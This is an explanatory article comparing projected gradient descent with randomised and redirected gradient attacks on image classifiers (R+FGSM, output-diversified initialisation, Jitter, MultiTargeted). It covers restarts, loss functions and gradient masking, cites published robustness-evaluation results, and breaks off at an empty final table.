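# Randomised and redirected gradient attacks on image classifiers, compared with projected gradient descent (PGD)

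## What is PGD, and how can it get stuck?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from an ordinary one. In images, the difference can be too small for a person to see. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for such inputs when the attacker can compute the model's gradients. It starts at a random point close to the original image, takes a series of small steps that raise the model's loss, and after each step moves back inside the limits on how far the image may change. Researchers use PGD to train classifiers to resist attack and to measure how well a trained classifier does so. It is still the usual test. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) evaluated small networks on pictures of clothing using 20 steps of PGD, random starts and three restarts.

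When PGD fails to find an adversarial example, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. Many published attacks modify PGD to make such misses rarer, often by adding randomness. Judging these attacks requires knowing what PGD does at each step and how it can fail.

### The setting

Let x be an image with correct label y and pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the classifier receives x + δ. The size of δ, measured by a norm, may not exceed a radius ε. Most of this literature uses the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, this limit lets any number of pixels change, each by up to ε. The perturbations with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε form the norm ball, which under this norm is a cube of side 2ε. Common radii are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (colour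 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes), 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes) and 0.3 on MNIST (grey handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels).

PGD needs white-box access, which means the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. Carlini and Wagner consider this a conservative assumption, because an attacker without access can train a substitute model and transfer the perturbation from it to the target. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) extends white-box access to any defence around the network, but if the defence makes random choices at test time, the attacker knows only their distribution, not their outcome.

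The result is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right and the attack finds an error inside the ball for 400 of those, robust accuracy is 50%. The true figure, over every perturbation in the ball, cannot be higher, because each error is real, but it may be lower, because the attack may have missed some. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that checking every perturbation is generally computationally intractable, so evaluations use this upper bound. A stronger attack lowers the bound, bringing it closer to the true figure.

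### Where the sign step comes from

The attacker wants the perturbation in the ball with the highest loss L(x + δ), where the loss is a number that grows as the model does worse on the true label. For a neural network nobody can write the answer down directly. Close to the current point, though, a linear function approximates the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the d pixel values. Only the sum depends on δ. The maximum norm limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise the sum one coordinate at a time, taking δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Hence

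δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). A pixel with a gradient of 0.5 and a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 move equally far. The sign is a consequence of the norm. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) sets out the same calculation for other norms: under the Euclidean norm the best step is the gradient itself, rescaled to the permitted length, and under the sum of absolute changes the best step alters the pixels with the largest gradients as far as they can go until the budget runs out.

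Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the sign step and used it alone as an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and moves every pixel by ε. They attributed its success to the number of dimensions. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, the step shifts the model's output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels although no pixel moves by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96m. For logistic regression the step is exactly optimal, because the loss depends only on a linear score and always rises as the score moves toward the wrong class. On a logistic model that distinguished 3s from 7s, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*,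 derive the same optimal step for linear regression.

In a deep network, the linear approximation gets less accurate farther from the clean image. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) measured the effect of one FGSM step of 8/255 on the units of a small CIFAR-10 network. The step switched 7.7% of the rectified linear units, which pass positive values and block negative ones, on or off. It also made 20.6% of the max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several inputs, select a different input. The gradient at the clean image does not account for any of these switches.

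The natural remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) does this with its basic iterative method, which starts at the clean image, moves each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale at every step, and clips the result to the ball and to the pixel range.

### The algorithm, line by line

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the attack its present form by starting the same iteration at a random point. For the maximum norm, the attack is as follows:

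1. Draw each coordinate of δ uniformly at random from [−ε, ε], and clip x + δ to the pixel range [0, 1].
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Take a sign step: add α · sign(gᵢ) to each coordinate δᵢ, where α is a fixed step size.
4. Project: if a coordinate of δ now lies outside [−ε, ε], set it to the nearer end.
5. Clip x + δ to [0, 1] again, so that the result is a valid image.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 for T steps.

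The word "descent" is a convention from optimisation. The attack increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. The clipping in line 5 can exclude much of the ball. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel of brightness 0.02 can rise by the full radius but fall by only 0.02 before reaching 0.

Line 2 requires one gradient evaluation, a forward and a backward pass through the model, so a run of T steps requires T evaluations. A restart is another run from a new random point, and R runs require R × T evaluations. In the conference version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) trained their MNIST network against 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, and their CIFAR-10 network against 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. The 40 MNIST steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the allowed interval is 0.6 wide, so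 a pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other.

Descriptions of PGD often leave out which point the attack should return. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD implementations in four widely used Python libraries returned the last point of the run, even when an earlier point had fooled the model and the last one did not. The successful attack is then not counted, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. Returning the best point of the run fixes this.

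### Three losses

PGD works with any differentiable loss, and three are common. A classifier computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, the negative log-probability of the true class y, and most classifiers are trained with it. The margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the true logit, so it is positive exactly when the model errs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call it the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. They also propose the third loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit.

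The division matters when the logits are large. The table compares two models that make the same decision on an image, but one model's logits are a hundred times the other's.

| Loss | Formula | True logit 5, others 3 and 1 | True logit 500, others 300 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | 0.14 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Margin | max wrong z − z_y | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | margin ÷ (largest z − third-largest z) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

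The gradient of the cross-entropy is (p_y − 1)∇z_y plus the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over the wrong classes. When p_y is very close to 1, all of these coefficients are very close to 0. Single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers as small as 10⁻⁸⁷ to zero, so when the coefficients are that small, the computed gradient is zero. The margin loss still has a usable gradient in this case, but it changes with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle make its gradient unusable too. The DLR loss does not change when the logits are shifted or rescaled.

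### Four failures

Sometimes a PGD run misses an adversarial example only because it stopped too soon. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one CIFAR-10 network with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Under 5 steps of PGD within a Euclidean radius of 0.5, it kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. Under 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%. More steps solved this problem, but more steps of the same kind don't solve some others.

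One way PGD can get stuck is in a cycle. Suppose there is a single pixel and the loss is f(δ) = −|δ − 1|, which has one peak, at δ = 1, where f = 0. Starting from δ = 0 with step size 2, PGD moves to 2 because the slope at 0 is positive, then back to 0 because the slope at 2 is negative. It alternates between these two points, where the loss is −1, and never reaches the peak. The gradient always points towards the maximum, but the step is too long. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the step does not shrink near a peak. With a step of 0.3, the run ends up alternating between 0.9 and 1.2, which is closer to the peak but still misses it.

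This is the simplest case of a general weakness. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) compares PGD with the textbook projected gradient method, which adds a multiple of the gradient itself, and observes that the step sizes that result from using the sign can prevent convergence even on convex problems. Croce and Hein see the same problem with any fixed step size, and their Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size as it runs.

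Restarts help with a cycle, but inefficiently. Suppose the allowed interval in the example is [−3, 3] and the start is uniformly random. With step 2, every run ends up alternating between two points on either side of the peak, and the better point is 0.5 from the peak on average. The best of five runs is 1/6 away on average, while a single run with step 0.3 always gets within 0.15. An experiment comparing one start with five at step 2 would therefore show a clear gain from random starts, even though a single run with a shorter step would do better.

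Such cycles are common in real networks, though not universal. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD from the clean image on twelve robust models from the public collection RobustBench, with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. They stopped each run when it revisited an earlier point, because a deterministic attack repeats itself from there. This saved about 90% of all steps on four of the five ImageNet models, but less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 models. They attribute the typical cycle to the boundary of the ball: the loss keeps rising towards some point outside, projection keeps the run on a face of the cube, and the steps along that face alternate between the two sides of the best point. They saw no cycles in the interior.

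A run on a truly robust image also ends up cycling, so a cycle doesn't prove that PGD missed an adversarial example. Doldo and colleagues compared their robust accuracies with those of AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks. All but one of the ImageNet figures were within one percentage point of AutoAttack's, the CIFAR-10 figures were within three, and the CIFAR-100 figures were within seven. On ImageNet, at least, most cycling runs were on images that AutoAttack could not break either.

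A poor local maximum is a different trouble, and no choice of small step removes it. Let the loss on [−4, 4] be

f(δ) = 1 − |δ + 2| when δ is at most 0, and f(δ) = 2 − |δ − 3| when δ is above 0.

The function f has a peak of height 1 at δ = −2 and a peak of height 2 at δ = 3, with a valley between them at δ = 0, where f = −1. With small steps, every run that starts to the left of 0 climbs to the lower peak, and every run that starts to the right climbs to the higher one. A uniformly random start reaches the higher peak half the time, and k independent starts all miss it with probability 1/2ᵏ. The clean image is at the kink, δ = 0. If the code applies the left-hand formula there, as the definition does, the slope is −1 and every run from the clean image goes to the lower peak.

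Whether stopping at the lower peak matters depends on the loss at which the model starts to misclassify the image. If it errs only when the loss exceeds 1.5, the only adversarial examples lie between 2.5 and 3.5, and a run that stays on the left side makes the image look robust when it isn't. If it errs whenever the loss exceeds 0.5, both peaks are adversarial. Long steps can cause a cycle, but here they also help. From δ = −2.5, a small step leads to the lower peak, while a step of 3 leads to 0.5 and then to 3.5, where the loss is 1.5. The run with the longer step ends in a cycle but still finds a higher loss. Haldar and Song describe how, for smooth losses, the input space divides into regions, and following the gradient continuously from anywhere in a region leads to the same stationary point. Long discrete steps can cross from one region into another.

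In a flat region the gradient is zero, or so close to zero that rounding error determines its value. PGD's sign step has the same length whether a gradient coordinate is 1 or 10⁻⁶, so small gradients alone do not slow it down. The problem arises when a computed coordinate is exactly zero, which makes its sign zero too, or when it is only noise, which makes its sign uninformative. This happens with the cross-entropy in the table above whenever a model is very confident. Croce and Hein demonstrated it on a published CIFAR-10 defence by running 100 steps of PGD after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Without rescaling, nearly every gradient coordinate was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness without changing any of its decisions.

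This also happens in networks that were not designed as defences. In one such network, Lee and Chandrakasan found many images on which an attack had failed and the loss was below 10⁻⁸. They then attacked the failures again with the second most likely class as the target, which makes the loss large again. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. The baseline had as many random starts as the corrected attack used evaluations in total, so extra random starts alone would not explain the drop. The correction lowered accuracy less on other networks, from 7.94% to 4.10% for one on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and from 4.06% to 3.73% for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

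Gradient masking is a property of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as a local gradient direction that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Many authors also count saturated, flat losses as masking. The two are worth separating because a flat region gives no direction, while a masked gradient can be large and point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues found three sources of masking in defences: operations that have no correct derivative, random choices at test time, and very deep repeated computation in which gradients vanish or explode. Of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference, seven relied on one of these, and adapted attacks broke six completely and one partly.

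Athalye and colleagues list four signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, random sampling finds errors where PGD finds none, and the success rate does not rise with the radius. Pintor and colleagues recommend removing the limit on δ. Every image can then turn into an image of some other class, so an attack that still fails has an optimisation problem. A symptom can have more than one cause. In the 2024 evaluation, the loss surface of the defence was full of spikes. Holding the defence's random choices fixed smoothed most of them away but left a significant local minimum in the loss, which the attack was trying to minimise, so removing the noise alone would not have been enough.

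### The restart experiment

If the starting point determines which peak a run reaches, restarting many times should show how much the peaks differ in height. Mądry and colleagues did this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a naturally trained and an adversarially trained network for each. In adversarial training, the network learns from PGD perturbations of the training images. For each of five test images per dataset, they started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ball and ran it until the cross-entropy loss levelled off. They also plotted the loss at each step for 20 runs on the same image.

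The final losses for any one image fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The losses in the 20 plotted runs rose together and levelled off after a few steps, most uniformly on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training made the final losses much lower. For the plotted CIFAR-10 image, the loss reached the tens on the naturally trained network but only about 0.2 to 0.3 on the adversarially trained one. A cross-entropy of 0.3 means the true class still has a probability of 74%, so none of the runs made the adversarially trained network misclassify that image.

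Mądry and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between every pair of end points and found that they were far apart, at close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball. That distance is roughly ε√(2d/3), or 6.9 for MNIST at ε = 0.3, where opposite corners of the cube are 16.8 apart. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two maxima, so the maxima were distinct, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. In terms of the two-peak example, PGD had found many widely scattered peaks of nearly equal height.

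From this they conjectured that if every local maximum PGD reaches has about the same loss, no other attack that uses only gradients of the loss should find a much better one, and a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They called PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order methods, which use gradients but no higher derivatives. Their tests were consistent with this. The adversarially trained MNIST network kept 94.0% accuracy after 40 steps on the margin loss and 93.2% after 40 steps of ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps on the margin loss and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. They conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, and claimed only that first-order methods would have difficulty finding them.

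The evidence is good for what it covers, but it supports conclusions about robust accuracy less well than it seems to, because losses in a narrow band can still fall on both sides of the point at which the model begins to err. In the 2018 version of the paper, going from one run to 20 on the adversarially trained MNIST network lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% at 40 steps, and from 91.8% to 89.3% at 100 steps. The starting point therefore determined whether the attack succeeded on nearly three images in a hundred. Durgule similarly observed that adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves under PGD. Other first-order rules have also done slightly better than PGD on the networks that Mądry and colleagues released. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) lowered robust accuracy by about one percentage point more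 than PGD with the same number of steps. That is compatible with a conjecture about "significantly better" maxima, but one attack is often reported to beat another by only a percentage point.

A hundred thousand starts can also miss small regions of the ball. In 3,072 dimensions, the points that avoid the outermost 1% of every pixel's range make up about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ball, so 100,000 uniform draws will almost certainly contain none of them. A high peak that PGD can reach only from such a set would not appear in the histograms. The networks are also well suited to PGD, since Athalye and colleagues examined this form of adversarial training and concluded that it does not obscure gradients. On a model with masked gradients, many restarts could end at a similarly low loss simply because they all follow the same misleading gradients.

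All the histograms also show cross-entropy. Changing the loss changes the peaks and flat regions of the surface, so agreement among cross-entropy runs doesn't show what a run on another loss would have found. Croce and Hein later measured the effect of changing the loss across 43 defended models, using PGD with momentum (each step keeps part of the previous one) and a step size of ε/4. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR.

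## How much do random starting points and random objectives gain?

An attacker can randomise both the starting point of a run and the objective it maximises. Restarts run by Mądry and colleagues suggest that the starting point matters a great deal for a few images and hardly at all for the rest. The effect of a random start is easiest to see in a one-step attack, where no later gradient can correct a bad start.

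### A random step before the gradient

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied ImageNet classifiers that had learned from one-step adversarial examples. These classifiers resisted one-step attacks but not attacks with several steps. Close to each image the loss had become sharply curved, so the gradient at the image itself was a poor guide to the loss farther away. The loss wasn't flat there: the average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in an ordinary network of the same design. Their attack, R+FGSM, leaves the image before it computes a gradient:

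x′ = x + α · sign(n), with each coordinate of n drawn from a normal distribution

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss at x′

The attack moves each pixel up or down by α at random, then by ε − α in the direction of the gradient's sign. Like FGSM, it needs one gradient evaluation.

*Make Some Noise* (2022) points out that the random step uses up part of the radius, leaving less for the gradient step. With α = ε/2, the two steps agree on about half of the pixels, moving them ε from their original values, and cancel on the other half. If the loss were exactly linear, R+FGSM would on average raise it by only half as much as FGSM, so any advantage has to come from finding a better gradient after the random step.

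Tramèr and colleagues measured that advantage on 10,000 test images with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. The gradient steps moved each image toward the class the model considered least likely. The table gives error rates, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
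| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step helped on all five networks, and by far the most on the two with adversarial training. A second gradient evaluation helped more than the random step on every network except the adversarially trained Inception v3, where the gradient at the clean image was a less useful direction than a random one. When Tramèr and colleagues retrained their networks partly on perturbations computed on other models, the two-step attack did better than the random step, which they took as a sign that the gradients had become meaningful again.

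Training against R+FGSM produced little robustness. An MNIST network trained this way kept over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. According to *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020), later work drew the starting point from the full radius, which made one-step training competitive with PGD training, but only for certain step sizes.

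PGD also draws its starting point from the full radius, but this doesn't limit which points it can reach as long as its later steps are long enough to cross the ball. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats the random start as a separate component of an attack and notes that one could apply it at every iteration, whereas PGD applies it once. PGD's later steps can correct a bad local direction but usually can't move the run to a different local maximum of the loss, which is why attackers restart from new random points.

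### The arithmetic of restarts

Let p be the probability that one run from a uniformly random start finds an adversarial example for a given image. One run fails with probability 1 − p. If the starts are independent, R runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

After R runs, another run helps only if all R failed and it succeeds, which has probability p(1 − p)ᴿ. In the two-peak example, where p = 1/2, the chance of success after one, two, three and four runs is 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. Each run takes as much computation as the one before but adds half as much to the chance of success, so the tenth adds only about a tenth of a percentage point.

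The chance p that a single run succeeds varies widely between images in a test set, and the expected robust accuracy after R runs is the average of (1 − p)ᴿ over the images. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, p might be 0 for 500 images, 1 for 440, 0.5 for 30 and 0.01 for the other 30.

| Runs | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected robust accuracy | 54.5% | 52.9% | 52.5% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

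The restarts change nothing for 940 of the images. The curve has nearly levelled off after 20 runs, but fifty times as many runs would lower robust accuracy by another 2.5 points. The average value of p is also a poor predictor of how much restarts help. It is 45.5% here, and if every image had that value, five runs would bring robust accuracy down to 4.8%.

Some of the 500 surviving images may have adversarial examples too, since p is also zero where a masked gradient leads every run astray.

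### What restarts gained in experiments

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran PGD 10,000 times on single MNIST images and plotted the final losses, marking the value −ln 0.1. Any loss above this value means the image is misclassified, because the true class has a probability below one tenth and at least one of the other nine digits must have a higher one. On some images, PGD exceeded this loss only from certain starting points.

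Their network was trained with clean logit pairing, a defence that adds a penalty on the logits. They also tested logit squeezing, a related penalty, and ordinary adversarial training. For each defence, they first changed PGD's step size and number of steps, then added restarts. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images, at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual radius for CIFAR-10.

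| Network | Default PGD | Longer and more steps | The same, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The MNIST figures in the last column took 10,000 runs of 200 steps, or two million gradient evaluations for an image that survives every run. The CIFAR-10 figures took 100 runs of 400 steps. On the squeezed MNIST network, better step settings gained 31.6 points with five times the default computation, and restarts gained a further 34.0 points with 10,000 times the computation of a tuned run. On adversarially trained networks, restarts gained 4.7 and 0.9 points. Restarts thus matter most where the loss surface is badly distorted, and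 even there poor step settings caused a large part of the shortfall.

Other checks of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks fit this pattern. *MemLoss* (2025) found that going from 40 to 200 steps lowered robust accuracy from 52.23% to 52.13%, and that extra restarts made only a nominal difference. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), 100 steps without restarts lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%, while an outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts gave 52.9%. The outside evaluation used only 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.6 points, and the true gain may be somewhat smaller or larger than the 4.3-point difference between 57.2% and 52.9%.

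Restarts seem to affect comparisons between models less than they affect the absolute figures. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoders almost identically using one and five restarts of ten-step PGD (rank correlation above 0.97). *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two kinds of attention layer in image models. Using three random starts per image raised the attack success rate on both but did not change their relative behaviour.

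Restarts can also raise an attack's measured success rate without improving the search. Suppose a defence makes random choices at test time and misclassifies an image on 2% of evaluations. If an evaluator tries the image 100 times and keeps the worst outcome, it counts as broken with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, even without a perturbation. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) warns of this effect and replaces the worst outcome with a hypothesis test on the probability of a correct prediction.

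### Why uniform starts look alike to the network

Uniform random starts lie far apart in the ball, as the end points in the restart experiment did, but they can produce almost the same network outputs. Close to the image, each logit changes by approximately g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, where g is now the gradient of that logit. When the δᵢ are independent and uniform on [−ε, ε], the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of ε‖g‖₂/√3. A sign step makes every term positive and changes the logit by ε‖g‖₁. If all the gradient coordinates have the same size, this change is √(3d) times the standard deviation, or 96 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. With unequal coordinates, the factor is smaller but usually still large.

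Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured how much random starts vary the outputs of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They drew ten uniform starts for each of 100 images, and the average distance between the resulting logit vectors was 0.38. Two steps of PGD from such starts increased it only to 0.43, presumably because every run increases the same loss by moving in much the same direction.

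### Output-diversified initialisation

To spread the starts out in the logits, Tashiro and colleagues gave each run a random direction there and moved the image along it before the attack began. They call this output-diversified initialisation (ODI). A restart goes as follows:

1. Draw a point uniformly from the norm ball.
2. For each of the C classes, draw a weight w_c uniformly from [−1, 1].
3. Take two sign steps of size ε that raise w₁z₁ + … + w_Cz_C, the weighted sum of the logits, and project onto the ball after each step.
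4. From the point reached, run PGD on its usual loss.

Each restart draws a new starting point and new weights, and the attacker keeps the best result. Two steps of size ε are enough to cross the ball. With ODI, the average distance between logit vectors was 6.41, about 17 times the distance with uniform starts. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by only 0.05 points across ten settings of the number and size of ODI steps.

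A random direction may also move the input away from misclassification. Half of all draws give the true class a positive weight, and the two steps then push its logit upward. Tashiro and colleagues found that a single run with ODI was sometimes worse than one from a uniform start, and that ODI's advantage appeared with more restarts.

An ODI step takes about as much computation as a PGD step, so PGD was compared with an attack that used ODI for two of its steps and PGD for the rest. Both attacks used the margin loss and 20 restarts.

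| Network | Steps per run | Uniform start | ODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training, ε = 0.3 | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet, feature denoising, ε = 4/255 | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The loss, step size and total budget are the same in each pair, so the change of starting points accounts for the gains of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on ImageNet. The uniform starts were also random, so the gains come from directing the randomness.

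In *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) obtained similar results with 2,000 model evaluations per image. They tried several ways of dividing these between restarts and steps because they had seen that the division mattered considerably. Adding ODI to PGD lowered robust accuracy by 1.1, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.0 points for four CIFAR-10 defences and by at most 0.2 points for three MNIST defences. It gained nothing on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The 2.0-point drop, from 27.1% to 25.1%, was for a defence that restricts the network's hidden features. An attack that follows the decision boundary lowered the same network's accuracy to 0.0%, so better starting points had removed very little of PGD's overestimate of its robustness.

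Tashiro and colleagues also tested six published CIFAR-10 defences with a single PGD run, 20 uniform restarts and 20 ODI restarts. The uniform restarts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points more than the single run and left the ranking of the defences unchanged. ODI lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points, and the defence that ranked third under PGD, with 56.49% accuracy, came last under ODI, with 39.52%. A ranking may therefore stay the same when restarts are added only because all the restarts miss the same adversarial examples.

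### Noise in the objective

ODI randomises the objective for two steps and then returns to an ordinary loss, whereas the Jitter attack keeps it random for the whole run. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) introduced Jitter in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. They first attacked 19 defended CIFAR-10 models and recorded the wrong labels, which clustered in pairs such as cat and dog, car and truck, or plane and ship. An attack that always targets the most likely wrong class may miss a less likely one that it could reach.

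Their loss first divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiplies them by 10 and applies the softmax, so the resulting probabilities q₁, …, q_C do not depend on the scale of the logits. It then adds fresh Gaussian noise nᵢ with standard deviation σ to each qᵢ at every forward pass. The loss is the Euclidean distance from this noisy vector to the vector Y, whose entries are 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The attack tries to maximise this distance.

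The gradient shows what the noise does. Up to a positive factor, it is the sum over the classes of

(qᵢ − Yᵢ + nᵢ)∇qᵢ

Without noise, a wrong class with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.01 in this sum. Noise with σ = 0.1 can give it a weight of 0.15 at one step and −0.1 at the next. The attack therefore follows a random weighting of the classes, as ODI does, but also keeps a term that pushes towards an error. The same noise would not help with the cross-entropy, which depends only on the true class's probability, because it would just rescale the gradient and the sign step ignores scale.

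Schwinn and colleagues used APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD, to measure the effect of each part of the loss on one model, whose unusually small logits make the cross-entropy ineffective. Robust accuracy was 52.34% with cross-entropy, 18.29% after rescaling the logits, 18.13% with the Euclidean distance in place of the cross-entropy, and 7.54% with the noise. Deterministic rescaling accounted for about three quarters of the gain, and randomness for the other quarter.

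With 100 steps, Jitter gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, margin and DLR on all 19 models. Its median advantage over the best of the other three was about half a point, and it exceeded one point on three models. The ablation covers a single model, so it is mostly unknown how much of this advantage came from the noise. Schwinn and colleagues also tuned the noise level σ separately for each model, on 100 images, from candidates that included zero. On a second model they report, the version without noise was more than three points weaker than the full attack. The attack with the DLR loss never made this model predict car or truck, while Jitter produced both labels.

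Extra computation helped Jitter, the noisy objective, most on the same two models. With five restarts of 200 steps, it lowered robust accuracy from 7.54% to 1.03% on one and from 47.85% to 43.62% on the other, and by about a percentage point or less on the rest. DLR with this larger budget still did worse than Jitter with 100 steps on every model. This comparison slightly favours Jitter, because DLR was the best of the three older losses on only three of the 19 models.

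### Trying the wrong classes in turn

If an attack fails because it targets the wrong class, the attacker can try every incorrect class in turn. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) call this attack MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Each run picks an incorrect class t and maximises z_t − z_y, the logit of t minus the logit of the true class y.

A linear classifier with one input and three classes illustrates the difference between random starts and chosen target classes. Moving the input left can make class 2 win. Moving it right raises the score of class 1, but never enough to cause an error within the allowed radius. The margin loss follows whichever wrong class is ahead, so it has a peak at each end of the interval, and only the left peak is an error. A run from a uniformly random start goes left half the time, so at least one of two runs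 succeeds with probability 75%. A run aimed at class 2 instead maximises z₂ − z_y, the score of class 2 minus that of the correct class. This difference is a straight line, so the run finds the error from any start.

More generally, if the logits are linear over the whole ball, running the attack once for each of the C − 1 wrong classes always finds the best perturbation. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, two runs of PGD on the margin loss succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs where an attack could succeed, and on 92.39% of those where a perturbation could reach only one wrong class. Gowal and colleagues point out that a good classifier has few wrong classes that a perturbation can reach, so random starts do worst on the models whose robustness is hardest to measure.

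Picking the target class at random would be less efficient than trying each wrong class in turn. If the attack can reach exactly one of nine wrong classes, nine random picks include that class with probability 1 − (8/9)⁹, or 65%, while trying all nine in turn always includes it.

The theorem is only a guide for real networks. Gowal and colleagues compared PGD and MultiTargeted using the same number of gradient evaluations for each. They tuned PGD by grid search but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed.

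| Network | Evaluations per image | PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
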